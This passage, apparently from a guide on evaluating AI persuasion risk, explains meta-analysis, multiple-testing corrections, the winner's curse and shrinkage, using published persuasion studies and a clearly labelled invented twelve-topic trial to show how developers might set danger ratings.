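The same methods can combine studies instead of topics. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked for experiments that compared AI persuasion directly with human persuasion. Their search found 112 different records, and seven studies met their criteria. These had 17,422 participants in total and provided twelve estimates.

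The outcomes included support for policies, intentions to act, whether people took the persuader's advice in a quiz, and ratings of how effective a message seemed. To combine them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, a standardized difference with a small correction for sample size. The pooled average was g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and an I² of 76%. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a g of 0.02 equals half a point. The researchers found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders.

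The article doesn't give a prediction interval, but its published figures are enough for a rough one. The calculation assumes that all twelve estimates have equal weight, which isn't quite true.

1. The confidence interval is 0.141 wide, so the standard error of the average is 0.141/(2 × 1.96) = 0.036.
2. With equal weights, the variance of a single estimate is 12 × 0.036² = 0.0155.
3. Since I² is 76%, τ² = 0.76 × 0.0155 = 0.0118, and τ = 0.11.
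4. The prediction interval is 0.023 ± 2.23 × √(0.0118 + 0.036²), or about −0.23 to 0.28.

The 0.023 is the average before rounding. With a standard deviation of 25, this range is roughly −6 to 7 points. So a pooled average close to zero was compatible with a new study in which either AI or humans had a clear advantage.

A developer can't use this interval to estimate how much its own model's effects vary between topics, because the seven studies also differed in their AI models, formats, outcomes and human comparators, and τ includes all of those differences. Five of the studies contributed two estimates each, so the meta-analysis contains less information than twelve unrelated studies would. A multilevel model with a separate layer for studies could account for this.

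The meta-analysis is also out of date as a guide to current models. Its search ended on 22 May 2025, and the models it covered ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. More recent trials, including those with elite debaters, have found clear advantages for newer models.

Changing which studies are included can also change the conclusion. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that carries out a meta-analysis from the literature search to the final report, and tests it on nearly the same question. The system found five of the original seven studies and added three others. One of the three was about which messages people preferred, and the 2025 meta-analysis's lead author judged that it wasn't directly relevant. This time, the pooled average from twenty estimates showed a statistically significant advantage for AI persuasion (0.143, interval 0.059 to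 0.226, I² = 88%).

Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two averages similar because they differ by 0.12, which is within the tolerance of 0.20 that reanalyses in the social sciences have used. That tolerance is too generous for a danger rating because, with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 0.20 is 5 points, as large as the invented threshold itself. The prediction intervals are easier to reconcile. The same rough calculation gives the automated analysis an interval of −0.24 to 0.53, which covers all of the 2025 interval.

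### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression can help explain why results vary. It predicts the size of the effect from characteristics of the topics or studies, such as whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. It gives more weight to precise estimates and uses τ to represent the variation that the characteristics don't explain.

The method needs many results for each characteristic. Deeks and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten, and warn that even ten may be too few if the characteristic is unevenly spread across them. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had a suitable design, with 24 models and one main characteristic, model size. A twelve-topic trial can examine one characteristic at most. The developer should choose it before seeing the results, because the three topics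 with the largest effects will always have something in common, whether or not it explains the effects.

When Hölbling and colleagues tested the type of AI model, the format and the subject area separately, none made a significant difference. When they put all three into one statistical model, every coefficient was significant, and the model explained 82% of the variation between estimates. They warn that this may be overfitting, meaning that the model fits the quirks of these particular studies and might predict new ones badly.

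The list of studies shows how serious the problem is. The combined model has six coefficients, including the starting level, for twelve estimates. But the two estimates from any one study always have the same values for all three characteristics, so the model is really using six coefficients to describe seven studies:

| Study | AI model | Format | Subject | Estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
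| 1 | Claude 3.x | Conversation | Other (quiz) | 1 |
| 2 | Claude 3.x | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| 4 | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| 5 | GPT-3.x | Single message | Other (propaganda) | 1 |
| 6 | GPT-3.x | Single message | Health | 2 |
| 7 | GPT-3.x | Single message | Politics | 2 |

In an ordinary regression on seven data points, five meaningless predictors would explain 5/6 (83%) of the variation on average. Hölbling and colleagues calculated their 82% differently, from the fall in τ², so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows that a high percentage is weak evidence when there are so few studies.

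The format coefficient is especially fragile. Single messages had an effect 0.05 lower than conversations when format was analyzed alone, but 0.49 lower in the combined model. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The combined model can therefore separate the effect of format from that of subject only by using the difference between politics and health in the GPT-3.x studies. The GPT-4 conversations also come from a small study that includes an unusually large effect, which Hölbling and colleagues think is probably due to personalized messages.

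The significance tests were also lenient. They used the normal distribution, even though fitting six coefficients to twelve estimates leaves only six degrees of freedom. Using the corresponding t-distribution with the same standard errors would raise the p-value for the difference between GPT-3.x and GPT-4 from 0.033 to about 0.08.

The automated analysis gives another reason for doubt. In the combined model of 2025, AI did worse against humans on politics than on health, by 0.22. In the automated analysis, it did better on politics, averaging 0.18 compared with −0.02 on health. The automated analysis doesn't adjust for the model or format, so the two results aren't strictly contradictory. But a developer couldn't use either to predict which topics its own model would be most persuasive on.

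## Correcting for many tests

A pooled average doesn't show on which topics the AI beats the human writer. To find those topics, the analyst has to test whether the AI's advantage on each one is greater than zero, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the AI has no advantage on any topic, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but twelve independent tests have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one.

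In the invented set, the top three topics (6, 5 and 4 points) have one-sided p-values of 0.0013, 0.0062 and 0.0228. The other nine p-values range from 0.16 to 0.93. Uncorrected testing flags three topics. The standard corrections for multiple testing flag one or two, depending on which kind of error they limit.

### Three procedures

The Bonferroni procedure divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here 12, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/12 = 0.0042. Only the referendum, at 6 points, passes.

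Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed this rule after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12. If it passes, flag that topic.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/11, the one after that with 0.05/10, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure.

The referendum passes again. The second p-value, 0.0062, is above 0.05/11 = 0.0045, so Holm's procedure also stops at one topic.

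The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value. The analyst compares it with 12/12 of 0.05, compares the next largest with 11/12 of 0.05, and continues down the list until a p-value is no higher than its threshold. The procedure then flags that topic and every topic with a smaller p-value. Here it flags two topics, because the third-smallest p-value (0.0228) is above its threshold of 0.0125 and the second-smallest (0.0062) is below its threshold of 0.0083.

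| Estimate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.0013 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 0.0062 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0228 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Topics flagged | 3 uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four true effects are zero, four are enormous and two are three standard errors above zero. Bonferroni's procedure detects both of the last two 44% of the time, while Holm's detects both 57% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggest that researchers neglected Holm's method because textbooks and papers presented it as a series of rejections instead of adjusted p-values. An adjusted p-value is easy to report. For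 the second topic, it is 11 × 0.0062 = 0.068.

Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals, which Holm's method can't make narrower. The corrected lower limit for the referendum is 6 − 2.64 × 2 = 0.7 points, far below the danger threshold of 5.

### What each procedure guarantees

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set of tests. Both keep it at or below 5%, no matter how many of the topics have real effects.

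Bonferroni works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 12 × 0.05/12 = 0.05. Holm's proof shows that the tests don't need to be independent, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that Bonferroni implicitly assumes they are. Independence would only allow a slightly looser limit for each test, 0.0043 instead of 0.0042.

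The proof for Holm's procedure has one more step. Suppose the AI has no advantage on m of the twelve topics. By the same sum, there is at least a 95% chance that all m of those topics have p-values above 0.05/m. In that case, Holm's procedure can't flag any of them, because its limit stays at or below 0.05/m until it has flagged one of them.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines this as the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. If no topic has an effect, every flag is false and the false discovery rate equals the familywise rate. Otherwise it can be much lower, so the procedure can flag more topics. The 5% limit applies to the average share over many hypothetical trials. In a single trial that flags two topics,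 the false share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence that covers comparisons of many treatments with one control group, such as persuasion trials in which several AI models share a human comparator. The extension doesn't cover negative correlations, which arise when the same group serves as the AI side of one comparison and the comparator in another, for example when a developer tests a new model against an old model and the old model against an essay.

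Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a stricter version that is valid however the tests depend on each other. It divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12 = 3.10 before the procedure begins. This version flags nothing in the invented set, though the referendum's p-value of 0.00135 is just above the limit of 0.00134.

The choice of error rate depends on how the developer will use the flags. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that familywise control matters when one false finding would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. That applies to a rating that goes up as soon as any topic shows an advantage, so such a rating needs Holm's correction. If the flags only determine which topics get a closer look, as with an alert threshold, a few false leads do little harm and Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice.

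### Testing a counting rule

A developer might prefer to raise its rating only if the AI beats human writers on at least two topics. Readers might apply a similar count to OpenAI's report of three wins out of twelve for GPT-4o. Counting significant results is a bad way to apply such a rule, because one of them can easily be a false positive. Suppose the AI has a huge advantage on one topic and none on the other eleven. The one topic will nearly always be significant, and the chance that at least one of the others is too is 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%. The developer would then raise its rating even though only one effect is real.

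In 2008, Benjamini and Heller proposed a proper test of the claim that at least r of k topics have an effect, which is called a partial conjunction. The analyst discards the r − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether chance alone could explain the remaining k − r + 1. Discarding them allows for the worst case, in which r − 1 effects are real and so large that they are certain to be detected.

For r = 2 in the invented set, the analyst discards 0.0013 and combines the other eleven p-values. There are several ways to do this, including:

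- Bonferroni: multiply the smallest remaining p-value by 11, which gives 11 × 0.0062 = 0.068.
- Fisher: add up the logarithms of the p-values and multiply by −2. The result, 32.5, has a p-value of 0.069 on a chi-squared distribution with 22 degrees of freedom.
- Stouffer: add up the eleven estimates in standard errors and divide by √11. This gives 3/√11 = 0.90 and a p-value of 0.18.

| Claim | Bonferroni | Fisher | Stouffer |
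| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one topic | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| At least two topics | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| At least three topics | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

All three methods support an AI advantage on at least one topic, but none supports an advantage on two or more. Stouffer's method gives the highest p-values because topics on which the human writer did better count against the AI. When all twelve topics are included, it is equivalent to the common-effect test of the average, so it gives the same p-value of 0.042.

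Testing for at least r real effects, with r = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a test fails, gives a lower bound on the number of real effects. Heller (2012) discusses this use in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. Here the bound is one. The Bonferroni version makes the same comparison at each r as Holm's procedure makes at that step, so both stop at the same count. Benjamini-Hochberg flagged two topics, but that isn't evidence at the 5% level that two effects exist, because the procedure allows some false flags.

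According to Bogomolov (2021), *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods of combining p-values require the p-values to be independent, while Bonferroni's works under any dependence. If several comparisons share a human essay, as OpenAI's probably did, Bonferroni is the safe choice.

Computer scientists have used the method for a similar problem. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) considers cases where one language-processing algorithm beats another on some datasets but not others, and proposes testing whether the first is truly better on at least u of the N datasets. Requiring it to be better on all N is often too strict, and requiring only one may be too weak. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, make the same point about combining medical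 studies, where one very strong result can be enough to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect in any study.

A rule that counts dangerous topics needs to test each topic's effect against the danger threshold instead of zero. With a threshold of 5 points, even the referendum has a p-value of 0.31 before any correction.

### The tests nobody counts

Covering many topics is only one reason a developer ends up with many tests. The developer may also measure several outcomes, try different prompts, test more than one version of the model and recruit in several countries, and each of these choices multiplies the number of tests.

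| Tests | Number | False alarms expected with no true effects | Chance of at least one, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 topics | 12 | 0.6 | 46% |
| × 4 outcomes | 48 | 2.4 | 91% |
| × 2 prompts | 96 | 4.8 | 99% |
| × 2 model versions | 192 | 9.6 | over 99.9% |
| × 3 countries | 576 | 28.8 | over 99.9% |

Outcomes from the same people tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance of at least one false alarm is lower than the figures in the last column. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms.

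If the twelve invented results came from a set of 96, the Bonferroni limit would be 0.05/96 = 0.0005, and the referendum result would no longer meet it. Readers who saw only the twelve could not know this.

Repeated looks at the data add tests too. Testing once when half the participants have finished and again at the end raises the false-alarm rate from 5%, the rate for a single test, to about 8%. Developers who want the option to stop a trial early can use a sequential design, which sets a stricter significance threshold for each look.

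Akbulut and colleagues set a good example in their nine manipulation studies by publishing a complete list of their 24 main tests. They also reported 72 follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions or countries and adjusted those p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. They left one set of results uncorrected, the correlations between the model's manipulative tactics and people's responses, and labeled it exploratory.

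The published counts show how much the choice of procedure can matter. The results below come from applying each procedure to the 24 odds ratios comparing the AI with the information cards.

| Procedure | Significant differences |
| --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 14 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 14 |
| Holm | 11 |
| Bonferroni | 10 |

Three results pass Benjamini-Hochberg but not Holm, and two of them are the only significant results in health. One of those health results is that the model changed more minds than the cards did when it had manipulative instructions. So the model beat the cards in all three domains if we control the false discovery rate (Benjamini-Hochberg), but only in policy and finance if we control the family-wise error rate (Holm).

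An analyst also has to decide which tests to correct together. A workable rule is to group all the tests that could each raise the same rating. If a significant result in any country would trigger the higher rating, the tests from every country belong in one group. The group excludes checks that can't affect the rating, such as whether participants in each trial arm had similar ages, and tests of last year's model, which had its own rating.

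### Naming one primary test

The simplest way to avoid a severe correction is to have one test that decides the matter and to write it down before the trial. The invented developer could register this:

> The primary result is the average difference between the AI and the human writer across the twelve topics, measured on the 0–100 attitude scale immediately after the conversation. The model is the release candidate without refusals, using the plain persuasion prompt. We will analyse the data once, after all 4,800 participants have finished, with a random-effects model and a one-sided 5% test.

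Each detail removes a choice that could otherwise become a hidden test. The developer can still report results for the other outcomes and prompts if it labels them secondary and either corrects them for multiple testing or calls them exploratory.

With this primary test, the p-value is 0.135, so the trial doesn't establish an average advantage. If the developer had named the referendum as the primary test instead, the p-value would have been 0.0013, with no correction needed. Both are reasonable primary tests, so the developer has to choose between them before seeing the results.

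Naming the referendum also makes a real effect on that topic easier to detect, because a single test doesn't need a stricter limit.

The developer can still test the other eleven topics if it tests the referendum first, at the full 5% level, and applies Holm's procedure to the rest only if the referendum result is significant. The familywise error rate stays at 5% because, if the referendum has no effect, the other topics are tested only after a false alarm on the referendum. In the invented set, the second topic is still not significant, since its p-value of 0.0062 is above the threshold of 0.05/11 = 0.0045.

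### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The main objection to correction is that it hides real dangers. With a true advantage of 5 points and a standard error of 2, an uncorrected test misses the effect 20% of the time. Bonferroni misses it 55% of the time with twelve tests and 78% with 96. Keeping the miss rate at 20% with twelve tests would take nearly twice as many participants per topic. A miss could let a propagandist use a dangerous model, while a false alarm may lead to some extra testing or a delayed release.

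The objection is right that correcting for many tests reduces power, but that doesn't justify skipping the correction. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that this loss of power has led many researchers to ignore multiplicity altogether. In a trial with 96 uncorrected tests, nearly every harmless model would set off a false alarm, and the people deciding on release would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

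It is better to choose the error rate based on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that, on average, 10% of topics have a true advantage of 5 points and the rest have none. The table gives the expected number of errors across twelve topics and their total harm, counting a false alarm as 1 unit.

| Level for each test | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
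| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42% (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2.16 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

If the two errors are equally bad, Bonferroni is slightly better than no correction. If a miss is ten times as bad, a 10% level for each test is the best of the four, which is looser than the usual 5%. The weights on the two errors and the 10% are guesses, and a developer may get them wrong. But if it publishes them, outsiders can dispute them, which they can't do when the developer doesn't state an error rate.

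Gelman and colleagues would drop this kind of error rate. They doubt that a true effect is ever exactly zero and worry more about getting its direction or size badly wrong. In their example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites, uncorrected tests found an effect at seven sites, Benjamini-Hochberg at six and Bonferroni at five. They fit a hierarchical model instead of making the tests stricter, and its shrinkage pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

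Their doubt that any effect is exactly zero has less force for one-sided persuasion tests, where a false alarm means declaring an advantage when the AI is no better than the human writer or is worse. An AI could easily be worse on several topics. The hierarchical model is still a strong choice because it uses all twelve results to judge each one and doesn't require the analyst to pick a cutoff. But it can't account for results that are left out, so if a developer runs 96 tests and models only the best twelve, the estimates will be too high.

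## Estimating the effect on the most persuasive topics

In the invented set, Holm's correction establishes that the AI beats the human writer on the referendum, but not by how much. The raw estimate of 6 points is above the danger threshold of 5, but it is probably too high because the referendum ranked first among the twelve topics partly through luck.

A topic can rank at the top because its true effect is large, because chance raised its estimate, or both, so the top estimates tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because twelve estimates can each be right on average while the highest of them is too high on average.

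Suppose the true effect is exactly 1 point on all twelve topics. The largest of twelve draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.63, so with a standard error of 2 the highest estimate averages

1 + 1.63 × 2 = 4.3 points.

The problem grows with the number of topics. In this table, every topic still has a true effect of 1 point and a standard error of 2.

| Topics tested | Average highest estimate | Chance that the highest estimate is above 5 | Chance that its ordinary 95% interval contains the true effect |
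| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2% | 95% |
| 12 | 4.3 | 24% | 74% |
| 50 | 5.5 | 68% | 28% |
| 700 | 7.3 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With 700 topics, the largest draw averages about 3.1 instead of 1.63. A developer whose model is rated by its highest raw estimate could therefore improve the rating by testing fewer topics. Spreading a fixed number of participants over more topics also makes each estimate noisier. If the invented developer divided its 4,800 participants among 50 topics, the standard error would double to about 4 and the highest estimate would average about 10 points.

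The 707-issue study shows that chance alone can produce a high raw estimate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ranked 688 of its policy stances by how far AI had moved people on each, with small adjustments for wording and initial agreement. The largest effect among the stances they selected was 21.3 points, about 12 above the study's average of 9.4. With about 68 people per issue, the standard error for one issue was probably at least 4 points. If so, even if the true effects were all equal, chance would put the highest of 688 estimates at least 12 points above the average.

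### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage corrects for this luck by pulling each estimate toward the pooled average:

shrunken estimate = pooled average + factor × (topic estimate − pooled average)

factor = τ²/(τ² + SE²) = 4.91/(4.91 + 4) = 0.55.

The factor is the share of a topic's lead that is real, on average. It equals I² when all the standard errors are equal. A noisier trial would have a smaller factor, which would pull the estimates further toward the mean.

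| Invented topic | Raw estimate | Shrunken estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referendum | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Second | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean of these three | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Each of the lowest two | −3.0 | −1.2 |

If the rating were based on the mean effect for the three most persuasive topics, the model would be exactly at the danger threshold with raw estimates and well below it with shrunken ones.

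If the random-effects model is right, a shrunken estimate needs no further correction when the analyst chooses the topic with the largest estimate. Topics with a raw estimate of 6 have true effects that average 3.8, whatever the analyst's reason for choosing them.

The 95% interval for the referendum combines the remaining uncertainty about that topic with the uncertainty about the pooled average:

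3.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 2² + 0.45² × 0.86²) = 0.7 to 6.8 points.

The interval includes the threshold, so the referendum's rating isn't settled. The interval is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if τ were known. Plausible values of τ range from 0.7 to 4.7 points, which give shrunken estimates for the referendum of 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Campaign advertising shows how narrow the spread of true effects can be. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The raw estimates varied widely, but the true effects on vote choice in the 2020 presidential race had an estimated average of 0.85 percentage points and a standard deviation of only 0.34. If the true effects followed a bell curve, about 95% of them were between 0.2 and 1.5 points. A raw estimate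 of 5 points was almost certainly inflated by chance.

The finding that no individual human persuader beat the AI also depends on shrinkage. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with expert humans and produced estimates for 318 individual persuaders. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Coached debaters averaged 9.7, and the best debater's estimate could hardly have been much higher, because the estimated spread between persuaders was only about 0.7 points. With about 25 conversations per coached debater, the model would keep perhaps 3% of anyone's lead over the group average.

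The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every persuader had equalled the AI, chance would have produced about 16. This is better evidence than the 9.9, but it still can't rule out one exceptional debater.

### The top estimate and the strongest topic

The shrunken figure of 3.8 is an estimate of the AI's effect on the referendum, not of its largest true effect among the twelve topics. The largest true effect may be on another topic, since the referendum has only about a 43% chance of having it under the fitted distribution.

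The largest of twelve true effects averages

1 + 1.63 × 2.2 = 4.6 points.

The highest of the shrunken estimates is therefore too low as an estimate of the worst case. The probability of danger is also higher across all the topics than for any one of them. The referendum has about a 20% chance of a true effect above 5 points, but the chance that at least one of the twelve topics has an effect that large is about 35%.

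In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate these questions for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that performs best in the test. They call the overestimate of the chosen option's true effect the selective winner's curse, and the overestimate of the best option's true effect the global winner's curse. The difference between the two is regret, the amount lost by choosing the wrong option.

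If developers ran many trials like the invented one, drawing new topics from the fitted distribution each time, the averages would be:

| Quantity | Average over many trials |
| --- | --- |
| Highest raw estimate | 5.9 |
| True effect on the topic with that estimate | 3.7 |
| Strongest true effect among the twelve | 4.6 |
| Selective winner's curse | 5.9 − 3.7 = 2.2 |
| Global winner's curse | 5.9 − 4.6 = 1.3 |
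| Regret | 2.2 − 1.3 = 0.9 |

The raw estimate is too high for both the chosen topic and the strongest one, but by different amounts. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no single correction was best for every goal. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when the options differed greatly, while using separate data to choose and evaluate an option worked best when the options were similar. A developer should therefore decide whether its rating concerns the chosen topic or the strongest one before picking a correction.

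### Bounds that allow for picking the winner

Unlike shrinkage, the Bonferroni lower limit for the referendum, 0.7 points, doesn't require a model of how effects vary across topics. It is a simultaneous bound, meaning that the limits for all twelve topics hold at once in at least 95% of trials, including the limit for whichever topic has the largest estimated effect.

A limit of 0.7 is strong evidence that the AI has some advantage on the referendum, but weak evidence that the advantage is dangerous. The limit would exceed the threshold only if the top estimate were above 10.3 points. A developer that flags every topic above an alert threshold can also use narrower bounds designed for such lists. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) develops these bounds for the top result and for all results above a cutoff.

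Economists have developed corrections that apply only to the top-scoring topic. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) uses the fact that this topic had to beat the runner-up. The runner-up's estimate was 5, so the referendum would not have won with an estimate below 5, and the analyst compares its 6 only with results above 5. The corrected estimate is the true effect for which half of those results would be below 6 and half above. Here it is 3.9 points, close to the shrunken estimate even though the method assumes nothing about how effects vary across topics. If the runner-up had been at 2, the corrected estimate would have been 5.9.

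The resulting interval can be extremely wide when the runner-up is close. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid by default, which also uses simultaneous limits to rule out extreme values. These are the results for the invented referendum:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 6.0 | 2.1 to 9.9 |
| Shrinkage | 3.8 | 0.7 to 6.8 |
| Simultaneous, two-sided | 6.0 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
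| Conditional on winning | 3.9 | −9 to 9.6 |
| Hybrid | 3.9 | −1.0 to 9.7 |

Shrinkage gives the narrowest interval because it relies on the strongest assumptions. All five intervals include the danger threshold, so we can't tell from any of the corrections whether the effect on the referendum topic is above it.

The main example in *Inference on Winners* is JOBSTART, an American job-training programme that researchers tested at 13 sites in the 1980s. They found a large benefit only in San Jose, where the programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

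A disappointing second trial doesn't prove that the first result was luck. In simulations based on the JOBSTART results, the winner's curse made the raw estimate for the winning site too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. But when Andrews and colleagues corrected the actual San Jose estimate, it changed by no more than $3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. They concluded that the programme's effects really did differ between San Jose and the new sites, perhaps because San Jose had close ties with local employers.

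### When shrinkage hides a real danger

Very large effects are very unlikely under a normal distribution, so the model tends to attribute a large estimate to chance. This is a serious problem if one topic differs in kind from the rest.

Suppose a developer tests 50 topics, each with a standard error of 2. The true effect is 1 point on 49 of them and 10 points on the last, which concerns an investment scam. The pooled average is about 1.2. Because 49 topics are identical, the estimated between-topic spread is only about 1.3 points and the shrinkage factor is 0.29. Even if the scam's raw estimate is exactly right, the model shrinks it to

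1.2 + 0.29 × (10 − 1.2) = 3.7 points,

with an interval from about 1.6 to 5.9. Shrinkage has moved a topic at twice the danger threshold to below it, and the interval excludes the true effect.

Andrews and colleagues found similar failures in simulations based on income mobility in American neighbourhoods. They shrank the estimates using a normal distribution and calculated 95% intervals for the neighbourhoods that ranked highest. Depending on the region, those intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time. On average, the intervals contained it less often where the true effects were further from a normal distribution.

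Analysts can check for this problem by comparing the highest estimate with the highest the model predicts. The scam's estimate is 3.7 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 50 should be about 2.2 above it. In the invented set of twelve, the referendum's estimate is 1.7 standard deviations above the average and the model predicts 1.6. This doesn't suggest that the referendum differs in kind from the other topics, but twelve topics are too few to rule that out.

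A heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, allows for rare large effects. A mixture is the simplest version to calculate. For example, the analyst might assume that 98% of topics have a true effect of 1 point, and that the effects for the other 2% come from a distribution with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Raw estimate | Shrunken, normal model | Shrunken, mixture model |
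| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

The mixture attributes the 5 almost entirely to luck and barely changes the 10. The drawback is that the 2% is an assumption, because a small trial gives almost no information about how common the rare topics are. The developer should publish the assumption and show the results for other values.

If the developer already knows which topics are likely to differ, it can model them as a separate group. Companies that run thousands of online experiments face the same issue. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), applying the same amount of shrinkage everywhere may be too aggressive when product areas or groups of users have different ranges of effects. An earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) at Meta, proposes shrinkage that adapts to each experiment, which makes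 the results less sensitive to the assumed distribution.

Grouping topics can change the estimates substantially. Suppose the top three topics in the invented set are all questions on an imminent ballot, and the developer had named ballot questions as a high-risk group before the trial. These three topics average 5.0 points and vary less than chance error alone predicts. The other nine average −0.3 points and vary about as much as chance predicts. Fitting a separate model to each group therefore gives an estimate of zero for τ in both groups and 5.0 points for every ballot question, exactly on the threshold, instead of the 3.8, 3.2 and 2.7 points estimated without grouping.

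The analyst has to define the groups in the plan before the trial. If they had grouped the ballot questions only after seeing the results, the 5.0 would again be the raw mean of the top three topics, and just as inflated by luck. Even with groups defined in advance, three topics are too few to show that τ is zero.

Shrinkage can also make topics look more alike than they are. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling people that a chatbot had been instructed to persuade them roughly halved its effect, and the shrunken estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. But each issue had only 25 participants, divided among three groups. If the standard error for one issue was about 10 points, roughly a quarter of the raw estimates would have the wrong sign even if the true reduction were the same on every issue. The shrunken estimates agree mostly because shrinkage pulled them toward the average.

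### Retesting on fresh participants

The cleanest remedy is to test the selected topics again on new people. The luck that put the referendum on top doesn't carry over to the second sample, so the new estimate needs no shrinkage or assumptions about other topics. Retesting would also show whether the investment scam's effect is closer to 3.7 points or 10.

The developer should base the size of the second trial on the shrunken estimate. To have an 80% chance of confirming an advantage of 3.8 points with a one-sided 5% test, the trial needs about 340 people per group. If the developer uses the raw estimate of 6 points instead, it will recruit only about 140 per group and miss a true advantage of 3.8 points more than half the time.

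Comparing the effect with the danger threshold of 5 points takes far more people. If the true advantage is 3.8 points, showing that it is below the threshold with the same error rates takes about 3,400 people per group, or 6,900 in all, which is more than the 4,800 in the whole original trial. If the true advantage is 2 points, about 550 people per group are enough.

The plan for the second trial should also cover these points:

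- **Selection:** Before the first trial, the developer writes down which topics it will retest, for example the top three and any topic it has named as high-risk.
- **Conditions:** The model version, prompt and attitude question stay the same. Otherwise, a lower result could come from the changes, as may have happened with JOBSTART.
- **Comparator:** The developer adds new human essays. If the AI did well partly because the original essay was weak, new participants reading the same essay would reproduce that advantage.
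- **Analysis:** The new data alone give the main estimate. Averaging them equally with the original 6 would bring back half of the original luck. If the developer retests three topics and reports only the highest, it creates a new, smaller winner's curse.

Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament among 1,154 online workers to select human persuaders, then invited roughly the top tenth to persuade new participants in the main experiment. These persuaders moved opinions 2.5 points further than randomly chosen workers did. Luck in the tournament can't explain that gap, because it was measured on new participants, but practice and better pay may have contributed to it.

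Retests of persuasive topics are harder to interpret if anything else changes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr selected 60 stances with earlier effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points and tested them on 1,500 new people. Without any disclosure, the chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points, which is in the lower part of the earlier range, as the winner's curse would lead us to expect. But they used a newer model and measured the change from before to after the conversation, whereas the original study compared people with a control group, so we can't tell from this result how much of the earlier effects was luck.

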